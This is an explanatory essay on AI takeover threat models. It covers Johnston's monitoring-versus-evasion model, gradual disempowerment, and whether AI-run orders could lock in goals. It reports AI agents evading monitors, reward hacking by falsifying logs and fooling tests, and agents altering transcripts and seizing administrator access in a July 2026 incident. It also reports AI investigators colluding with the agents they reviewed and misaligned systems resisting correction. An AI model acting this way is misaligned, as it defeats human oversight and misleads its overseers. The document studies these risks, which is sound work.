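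AI work adds to m when it is cooperative and to e when it is not, so AI can both help and harm oversight. Larger and faster systems also add to e just by being harder to monitor. When q rises, less work goes into monitoring and more into evasion, so the share fixed, f, falls and U rises further. If q reaches 100%, no cooperative work is left to build better monitors, and the loss of control is stable.

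Under Johnston's central estimates, the share eventually settles at about 25% regardless of where it starts, well above the 10% that Johnston treats as high risk. Halving the leakage or roughly tripling investment in monitoring would keep the share below 10%, but slightly worse rates would lead to a complete takeover.

With other values from the ranges Johnston considers, a small difference at the start does decide the outcome. Suppose uncooperative work reproduces 20% better than cooperative work (r = 1.2), it is five times as good at evasion as cooperative work is at monitoring, and leakage is only 0.6%. If the other values stay at their central estimates and monitoring adjusts immediately, the equation gives:

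| Uncooperative share at the start | Misbehaviour fixed (f) | Uncooperative share of new work (U) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 19.8% | 11.9% | Falls to about 5% |
| 16% | 17.7% | 16.1% | Rises towards 100% |

The tipping point is at about 14%. Near it, the share moves by little more than a tenth of a percentage point each time the amount of AI work grows 2.7-fold. A sudden jump past the tipping point, which could happen if agents discover a new way to pass on their behaviour, is therefore more dangerous than gradual drift. In Johnston's simulations, 35% of futures stay below the 10% line, but only 20–29% do when leakage and reproduction rates fluctuate.

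*AI 2027* contains such a jump. Johnston represents the change from Agent-3 to Agent-4 as a rise in leakage to 90%. In the model, observed misbehaviour then rises for a while, because the new agents need time to develop better ways of hiding. This fits the warning signs that OpenBrain's researchers find. After the jump, developers would have to become about 30 times as productive at both monitoring and fixing problems to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. A gradual increase in leakage could reach the same endpoint with no obvious warning.

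Johnston acknowledges that the model is rough. It assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, although most of today's misbehaviour doesn't. If only a tenth of it spread, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. The model also leaves out open conflict between the two kinds of AI, and the possibility that developers would spend more on safety when they see more misbehaviour. It is more useful for understanding how developers could start to lose control than for predicting a takeover.

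### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread at a similar pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A model may score very well on a test years before a hospital can rely on it, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

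Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A brilliant agent that can't move money, change its own permissions or give orders has little power. People decide whether to grant it more, and would normally do so only after it had proved reliable in less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control without solving alignment perfectly, by using audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. More and more human jobs would consist of supervising AI. They doubt that AI could greatly outperform trained people at predicting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

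If they are right, the second half of *AI 2027* moves far too fast. Armies and ministries would not reorganise themselves around Agent-5 within a few months, and errors along the way would give them reasons to stop.

The first half is less vulnerable. OpenBrain uses its agents itself, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt them. *AI 2027* also allows for some of the bottlenecks, so 200,000 very fast coders only quadruple the rate of progress. In response to doubts about persuasion, *AI 2027* says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

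A good track record is useful evidence that an agent is reliable, because an unreliable agent will sooner or later make a visible mistake. It is much weaker evidence that the agent's goals are safe, since a misaligned agent may behave well because it expects to gain more power that way. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend limiting what agents can do whether or not they seem trustworthy. The July 2026 incident supports that advice, since OpenAI's agents got as far as they did partly through ordinary security failures. But it also shows that agents can take permissions nobody decided to give them.

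The two groups have since narrowed their disagreement. In a joint essay from November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI-driven progress inside a company. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether strong artificial general intelligence is likely soon.

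### The forecast returns to 2027

For the first year, events seemed to favour the slower view. The AI Futures Project pushed its median forecast for superhuman coding back by 1.5 years in July 2025, and later corrected an error in one of the scenario's graphs. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to roughly 75% in July.

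Forecasts for an "automated coder" had already begun to move earlier again. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), introduced a new method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and moved the dates only slightly.

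On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast was a large change from August, when even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

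METR's study of Anthropic, published five days earlier, was the main reason. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report on the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo's change of mind. Using a score that combined the results of many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

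This would also bring forward the dates in Johnston's model, which assumes that AI speeds up developers by only 20%. In that model, a 1.7-fold speed-up means that AI contributes 0.7 times as much as people do. If AI's contribution doubles every five months, as Johnston assumes, it would match the human contribution in less than three months.

The estimate is uncertain, though. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and near the bottom of that range there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that are easy to check, but much research has neither. The 80% figure is a guess that METR calls very uncertain. METR also judged that changes in the growth of training compute can't explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the specific evidence for this. The study concerns the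 speed of research, so it makes the first step of *AI 2027* more likely to happen soon but doesn't make the later steps more likely to follow.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, though the group hopes for one. In July it had called for slowing AI research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

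## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without an attack

In *AI 2027*, misaligned agents plot for months to take control from people. In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a less dramatic way of losing control in a post called *What failure looks like*. He expected companies and governments to be using AI almost everywhere before things went wrong, and doubted that a single malicious system would take its makers by surprise. He described the failure in two parts, one ending "with a whimper" and the other "with a bang".

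### Getting what you can measure

Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error, which requires a way to score the results. It is easy to score whether Bob voted for Alice, but much harder to score whether voting for her helped create the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects AI to make people far better at reaching goals that are easy to score than goals that are hard to score.

A police force, for example, can count reported crimes and ask people how safe they feel. Systems that get better and better at improving those numbers may at first catch more criminals, but eventually suppress complaints and hide the force's failures. Companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own more on paper, while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving.

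For a while, people could fix such problems by choosing better measures. As the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to choose the measures too, and would have to train that AI by trial and error as well. The result would be reward hacking on the scale of whole institutions. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

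### Failures that come together

The second part concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training, because good work could earn it more responsibility. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce one, but thought it would be hard to get rid of. If people promote the systems that seem most helpful, seeming helpful is the best way to gain influence. People would also need AI systems to look for the problem, and those systems might also seek influence.

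At first, influence-seeking systems behave well, because any that misbehaves loses its position. This good behavior ends once people would be unable to recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong at about the same time. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might start one. A few systems fail, which puts others in situations unlike their training, and they fail too. People can't easily run everything by hand, and the remaining influence-seeking systems are too sophisticated to remove. People could also lose control quietly. For example, a general might give an order that is never carried out, and officials who try to respond might find that their own systems ignore them too.

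*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) explains more clearly why the failures would coincide. In a world full of AI systems, one that misbehaves is a small problem because others will stop or report it. Whether a system gains by rebelling therefore depends on what the others will do. If a takeover needs 40% of all systems to join, and each system expects only 10% to do so, none of them tries. If a war then disrupts human oversight so badly that 10% would be enough, every system that would prefer a takeover has a reason to join, although none has changed its goals or sent a message.

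Christiano also described ways a system could get a high score it didn't earn, such as flattering the people who judge it, writing code that fools their tests, falsifying logs, or tampering with a server so that nobody can find out what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower everyone who might later lower the score. Punishing the failures that people catch could teach a system to behave, or it could teach the system to avoid only the cheating that is small enough for people to correct.

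Christiano put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent". The early steps are now less speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents altered transcripts and took administrator control of a software store to pass a test. Nobody yet knows which of the two lessons later models will learn from being corrected.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system wanted influence. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. They think this is partly due to deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but more because these institutions have always needed people to function.

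Companies have to pay the workers they need. Workers spend their wages, so companies can profit by making what workers want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make things for them.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human soldiers has to consider that they may refuse to fire on a crowd. If automated systems generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, the government would no longer face either constraint.

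Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most cultural content, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

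Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any agent seeking power. An agent that handles insurance claims exactly as the insurer asks can still lead the insurer to dismiss its human staff. Competitors then have to follow or charge higher prices. States face similar pressure from rivals with faster, cheaper armies and administrations.

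### One loop through all three

The losses can make each other worse. For example, a country's insurers might replace most of their claims staff with AI agents and spend part of the savings on lobbying against a rule that a person must review every refused claim. If the former employees then live on state benefits funded by taxes on AI profits, the government would depend more on the insurers and less on the former employees.

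Meanwhile, most people get their news through AI systems that large companies run, and much of what they read describes human review as slow and unfair. Opposition fades, and the government drops the rule. Banks and hospitals then replace their staff too, which leaves more money for lobbying and more people on benefits.

Redistribution through state benefits is meant to protect people from economic harm, but it does so by making them more dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

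The same links could have the opposite effect. Angry voters could strengthen the rule, which would save jobs and preserve the voters' economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe many such connections but don't estimate how strong they are, so their argument shows that a downward spiral is possible but not that it is the likely result.

### A worked example: workers and the state budget

European data give a rough idea of how much a state relies on its workers. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculate that workers in the European Union received 51.9% of value added, the income that production generates, in 2023. The average tax rate was 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. For every €100 of value added, labour therefore brought in

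€100 × 0.519 × 0.370 = €19.20,

and capital brought in €9.43. The table keeps the tax rates fixed and lowers labour's share.

| Labour's share of income | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Labour's part of this tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.9% | €19.20 | €9.43 | 67% |
| 25% | €9.25 | €14.70 | 39% |
| 5% | €1.85 | €18.62 | 9% |

Suppose a government must choose between two equally expensive projects. Better health care would raise workers' earnings by 10%, while cheap electricity for data centres would raise capital income by 10%. At the 2023 shares, health care would bring in €1.92 of extra tax and the data centres €0.94, so even a government that cares only about revenue would choose health care. If labour's share were 25%, health care would bring in €0.93 and the data centres €1.47, so that government would choose the data centres. At 5%, the data centres would bring in ten times as much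 extra tax as health care.

The example assumes that tax rates never change, that each project affects only one kind of income, and that the government ignores elections, unrest and ordinary decency. It also leaves out taxes on consumption. Growth would make the picture less bleak. If the economy were ten times as large by the time labour's share reached 5%, workers would earn nearly as much in total as they do now, and health care would bring in nearly as much extra tax, though the data centres would bring in far more.

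Labour's share of income also differs from people's share, because people could still receive all of the income if every citizen owned stock in AI companies. The table measures the state's dependence on people's work, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

Bastani and colleagues' own main scenario is much milder. Automation lowers labour's share by roughly 4.5 percentage points, the economy grows by 12%, and wages rise. If public services keep up with demand, the government's deficit grows by almost 1% of value added. If the government holds services at their old level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%. Even in this mild case, the government has a financial incentive to let services fall behind demand as people become richer.

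Oil states are the usual comparison, because their governments rely more on oil income than on taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to provide jobs and subsidies while sharing little power. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway has kept both its oil wealth and its democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Norway's example supports the paper's main recommendation to tax AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

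### Who could turn back, and at what cost?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful test. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and also that they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating a great deal to AI doesn't meet that test by itself. The answer depends on how far the process has gone:

| Stage | Who could reverse it | Main cost |
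|---|---|---|
| AI helps people do their jobs | Companies and individual users | Some lost productivity |
| AI replaces most workers, but people still run governments and armies | Voters and governments | Slower growth than rival countries, and retraining |
| AI does most of the work of ministries, police and armies | Leaders, if the systems obey them | Years of disrupted public services |
| AI systems resist, or people cannot live without them | Possibly nobody | Breakdown of food and power supplies |

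Most people are probably still at the first stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

At the second stage, a country that limits automation on its own falls behind economically. If two economies start out equal and the one that limits automation grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 10%, the second will be 3.7 times as large after 20 years. Fewer people will also have the skills to take work back from AI, because students and employers stop investing in training for a job once they expect AI to take it over.

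Countries may also struggle to pay for a reversal, especially if they have no large AI companies. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a tax on robots works as intended but misses most of the lasting profit. A foreign AI company can charge its local business a licence fee and report the income elsewhere. Only a tax on AI revenue or on the licence fee reaches that money.

The third stage may be hard to recognise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect subtle losses of human control until they have given up their authority. Checking for such losses would itself depend on AI. METR used AI agents to investigate the July 2026 incident, and they often sided with the agents they were reading about. A government checking whether it still controlled its ministries could face the same difficulty on a far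 larger scale.

Up to this point, turning back gets harder but remains possible. If the systems still obeyed, leaders could order them to train people and gradually return the work. Irreversibility depends on the fourth stage, which misaligned goals make much easier to reach because they give agents a reason to resist correction. If AI already runs most institutions, misaligned agents don't have to seize them, only stop people from taking them back.

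### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of this scenario either still depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control. The second outcome is bad, but it is different from everyone losing control.

The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would have truthful advisers, more capable than any human, who would warn them if they were about to lose control. There would be few enough of them to reach an agreement, and dealing with each other repeatedly would make cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

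Ordinary citizens might have AI representatives too, but in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Jan Kulveit argues that companies and governments would have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today might outwit its human lawyers, but would probably lose with a cheap model against the company's best model and a huge compute budget. The company's agents can also share information and work towards one goal, whereas the agents of a million citizens have a million different sets of instructions. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would still need a state committed to empowering them.

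This is a good answer about citizens, but not about Davidson's leaders, who would have the best models available. Davidson also constructs a scenario that goes further, to make the opposing case as strong as possible. In it, about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, many of whom prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Truthful AI exists, but the people who insist on it are a shrinking minority.

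The amount people delegate is therefore a poor measure of the danger. *Who's in Charge?* similarly argues that deferring to an AI isn't harmful to individuals in itself, but becomes so if it leaves them with distorted beliefs or with value judgements that aren't really their own.

### Ownership, votes and resistance

People can own things without working. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give people the money.

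Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He adds that kings once had absolute power and are now figureheads. This example partly works against him, because Charles I of England was executed after losing a civil war, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual decline. Duvenaud also concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share forever.

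One serious objection to the claim that everyone would lose power is that people who own property could keep theirs. But people who own almost nothing would have to rely on their votes.

Duvenaud expects those votes to count for less, because pressure from rival countries would stop politicians from keeping their promises to protect jobs. He notes that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. But governments later agreed to limit nuclear testing and proliferation, so competition between states doesn't rule out political choice. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures that depend on such choices, including human oversight of critical decisions, higher taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They regard these mostly as stopgaps, because each would reduce profits and so create a reason to evade it.

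Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline treat people as passive, because they include feedback that speeds up the process but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as resistance from workers. Textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people whose living depends on it and people it has displaced. The outcome could also differ between the United States, Europe and China, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

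Duvenaud thinks resistance could make governments more repressive. If 30–40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a government might believe it could not survive without restricting them, and it would no longer need them to move around freely for work. Historical revolts are not reassuring either, since the machine-breakers didn't stop the power loom. Strikes are most useful early on, while employers still lose money when people stop working. Later unrest could even be the kind of shock that sets off Christiano's correlated failure.

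A slow process gives people time to respond. Davidson adds that, during those years, millions of AI systems could be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, so moderately misaligned AI might not stay that way for long. Either the work would succeed, or the systems would turn out to be sabotaging it, which is the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Duvenaud similarly thinks the most likely future is that people will be partly disempowered gradually, then lose control faster through a failure of alignment. The earlier decline would still matter, because it would determine how much of the economy, the government and the army AI already ran when alignment failed.

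## AGI and Lock-in: could an order run by AI last for millions of years?

Human empires and dictatorships end, most of them within a few centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by AI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. If so, people who lost control to AI agents, whether suddenly or gradually, might not be able to outlast them. But the paper is mainly about people who use obedient AI to fix the future in place, so applying its case to misaligned agents takes some further argument.

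### What the paper claims

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It doesn't need superintelligence, and it allows for some years of further work after AGI arrives. Given that, Finnveden and colleagues make three claims:

1. An institution could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
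2. With enough investment, it could staff itself with AI systems that would very probably pursue those goals competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

These are claims about what is feasible. The paper says little about whether anyone would want to do it.

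Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the future as locked in at some moment if there was real uncertainty about it before that moment and much less afterwards. They measure uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how they tend to turn out. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it is often unclear who counts as able to make the change. For example, if the AI guardians of a constitution could amend it but were designed never to want to, it is unclear whether amendment is possible, but the observer can still predict that it won't happen. They admit a drawback of their definition, which is that a thoughtful society that has made up its mind counts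 as locked in just as much as one stuck with a tyrant's first idea.

### Why regimes have fallen so far

An obvious objection is that rulers have tried to build lasting regimes before and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could weaken each of four causes of instability in past states.

**Foreign intervention.** The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without conquering it. Japan almost gave up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian states last only if each generation of leaders believes in the system, but that they have to expose future leaders to freer countries or fall dangerously behind them. A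 world government would have no rivals and so would not face this dilemma, which is why Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger.

When a ruler dies, the successors usually want something different. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. AI systems don't age, and an assassin would have to find every copy. If Sandberg is right, though, removing death would do little by itself to keep a ruler in power, because something else would soon bring the ruler down.

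New technology has changed people's values before. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes once people or AIs had invented everything important. The changes might stop mattering earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up.

**Internal revolt.** Many coups succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside. Loyal AI soldiers would do neither, so rebels would have to defeat the state outright, and the state could watch them closely. An institution with enough military power could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues also consider a less extreme arrangement, in which every person has an AI watcher. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented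 for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and another decade of such declines would reduce the annual cost to between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion.

According to "AGI and Lock-in", much less would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. The paper's main concern for the institution is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if the world is centralised, whereas a decentralised world would survive it.

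### Keeping a file intact

An order run by AI has to preserve its goals to last a million years. Suppose those goals are stored in multiple copies, each taking up 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, enough for a model with 625 billion weights at 16 bits each. Suppose also that every bit in every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, independently of the others. Once a year, a repair program compares the copies and sets each bit to the value most copies have.

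With five copies, a bit goes wrong for good only if at least three flip in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance is about

10 × (10^-6)^3 = 10^-17 per bit per year.

Multiplying by 10^13 bits and a million years gives about 100 wrong bits. Other numbers of copies work the same way:

| Copies | Flips needed in one year | Wrong bits after a million years |
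|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 4.3 trillion |
| 3 | 2 | About 30 million |
| 5 | 3 | About 100 |
| 7 | 4 | About 0.00035 |

With seven copies, there is about a 1 in 3,000 chance that any bit is wrong at the end, and all seven together take up less than 9 terabytes. Finnveden did a similar calculation, assuming daily repair and the error rate of ordinary computer memory, and found that five copies would have a 99.99% chance of keeping a petabyte, 800 times as much data, intact for a billion years.

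The data need constant maintenance, because no voting scheme can recover them once all the hard drives have lost their magnetism. Somebody has to keep making drives, supplying power and replacing old parts. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a building, but copies on other continents would survive.

A faulty update to the repair program is worse, since every site runs it. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a shared fault corrupts all the copies before it is detected. Over a million years, we should expect ten such disasters, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Keeping seven thousand copies instead of seven would not improve these odds. Running different software at each site and keeping some copies offline would help, but nobody could measure the remaining risk, because faults that rare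 would almost never turn up in testing.

### Surviving a million years of politics

The chance of staying in power can be calculated similarly. If an order has a constant chance h of being overthrown each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t, and its half-life, the time it has a 50% chance of surviving, is about 0.69/h years. A yearly risk of 1% gives a half-life of 69 years, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 gives 6,900 years. A half-life of a million years requires a yearly risk below one in a million. Calling an order "very likely" to persist implies much better than even odds, and a 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

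No track record could show that an order's yearly risk of collapse is low enough for it to last millions of years. An order with a yearly risk of 0.3% has a 5% chance of surviving its first thousand years, so surviving that long wouldn't rule out a half-life of only 230 years. Confidence that an order will last a million years has to come from understanding what could bring it down.

Ord put the risk that natural disasters destroy humanity or permanently ruin civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, an AI order as fragile as human civilisation would last about a million years on average, even if asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics were the only threats to it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be much harder to destroy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants. Machines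 that ran on nuclear power wouldn't need sunlight or plants, and they wouldn't catch diseases.

The yearly risk of being overthrown may also change over time, and that can matter more than where it starts. An institution that isn't perfectly stable at first could aim to survive a few decades and spend them working out how to survive a few centuries. If its risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, it has about a 49% chance of never being overthrown. An order whose yearly risk starts at one in a million but doubles every thousand years has a half-life of under 9,000 years.

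The economist Robin Hanson suspects that orders get weaker as they age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that large software systems become so tangled by haphazard changes that their owners eventually discard them and start again. Legal systems get more complicated and harder to change, and empires rise and fall. Companies seem to die at about the same rate whatever their age, although older ones grow more slowly. Hanson also cites a 2023 survival analysis by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they got older. A permanent order would need its risk of collapse to fall as it aged, and none of these examples shows that pattern.

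Existing software may not be a good guide to an AI order, though. Software gets tangled largely because its users keep wanting new features and its hardware keeps changing. An institution that had stopped technological change would have far fewer changes to absorb. But it would be badly prepared for anything new, and without rivals it would have little reason to find out how badly prepared it was.

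### The same text with a different meaning

A perfect copy of a goal doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep acting on it in the same way. People still have the text of the Bible, for example, but they can't ask the people who wrote it how it applies to gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could solve this problem by letting an institution store minds as well as texts. Whenever a difficult case came up, it could start a fresh copy of an AI that dates from the institution's founding, explain the situation and ask how the goal applies.

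Most of the agents, however, would have to work in the world and learn from it, and learning could change their goals. Error correction protects data from accidental damage, but not from changes the system makes to itself while working as designed. It would be enough if an AI kept its goal in a separate file that learning never changed, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's may be too.

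Goals can also become ambiguous when circumstances change. If agents that came out of training wanting high test scores took over the world, nobody would set them tests any more. One copy might write itself very easy tests and pass them forever, while another might collect compute for the hardest test it could devise. The copies would have the same weights and the same stored goal, but they would want to use the same chips for different things.

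The paper offers several defences against drift. An institution could reset its agents often, and have agents that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. It could also brief several fresh copies in different ways, let them argue, and take a majority vote. If each of 101 copies has an independent 10% chance of misreading the goal, the majority will almost never get it wrong. But the copies share a weakness, much as the storage sites shared a repair program. If an argument is persuasive enough to mislead each copy 60% of the time, the majority will go wrong in about 98% of cases, which is worse than relying on a single copy.

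Testing has gaps as well. An AI could pass every test and behave badly only when it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading an AI's internal workings would fill this gap. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all internal drift if it wanted to, but they don't claim to have ruled out every source.

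As a last resort, the institution could stop its agents from thinking about anything that might change their minds, by banning philosophy and perhaps most science. This is partly why "AGI and Lock-in" makes its most confident claim about stability for millions of years on Earth, which is compatible with complete stagnation. Stagnation would eventually be fatal, because the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years. The paper also considers the possibility that curious minds would all reach similar values if they thought for long enough. In that case, only institutions that prevented such thinking could keep arbitrary goals.

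### Could misaligned agents get this far?

Finnveden and colleagues assume that somebody has learned to make AI systems that reliably share a chosen goal, and they decline to discuss stability after an AI takeover. Misaligned agents would exist because people had not learned to do this, and the agents would face the same problem when they built successors.

Misaligned AI agents might find it easier than human rulers to lock in their goals. An agent can copy its own weights, while a human ruler can't copy a loyal general. Once the agents had no rivals, they wouldn't need better models, and they could spend a great deal of time and resources checking any they did build. "AGI and Lock-in" makes these points about people, but they apply to agents too. The agents would also have some disadvantages. Nobody designed their goals to be clear or stable, and their copies might turn out to be rivals,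 like Carlsmith's egoists. "AGI and Lock-in" describes the same danger with digital copies of human brains, each of which would care about its own happiness.

A large and mixed population of agents would also have to become more like a single power. Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making body at the top a singleton. The body could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, as long as it can settle major questions and put down any threat to its position. Agents might form a singleton in a few ways.

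One group could win outright. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), suggests that AI could speed up science so much that a lead of a few months would be worth several centuries of progress. *AI 2027* and Cotra's account describe how a group might gain such a lead from inside one company. The winners would then have to keep their own copies obedient for as long as they wanted to rule.

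Rival groups could also make an agreement. Normally, a promise of peace can't be relied on if one side will later be strong enough to break it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the parties could instead jointly design an AI system whose goal is to uphold the compromise for its own sake, and give it control of the weapons. Each party would need to check that the others hadn't built in a hidden loyalty, which requires the same methods for reading an AI's goals that people still lack.

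Agents could go further and replace themselves with a common successor, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*, so that no party is left to break the deal. This would suit agents that care only about results, but not agents that want to keep existing.

Several powers might also maintain a stable order. Karnofsky suggests that the major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving each other alone, or that settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Each power could then do as it liked in its own region forever, and people would depend on at least one region having rulers who cared about them.

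Lock-in doesn't have to happen quickly. Karnofsky argues that a society that isn't locked in could become so in any year, whereas even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it indefinite. Suppose the chance of entering a locked-in state is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of leaving one is 1 in a million. In the long run, the world would spend about 99% of its time locked in, even if thousands of years of rivalry came first. This share depends on the chance of leaving. If that were 1 in 1,000 per year, the share would drop to about 9%.

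### How strong are the objections?

Karnofsky described lock-in as one of the two weakest points in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including ageing, the turnover of generations, natural shocks and the difficulty of knowing what is happening in a large country. He worries about one other source of change, competition between societies, because advanced powers could still attack each other. He is "far from confident" in his thinking about this.

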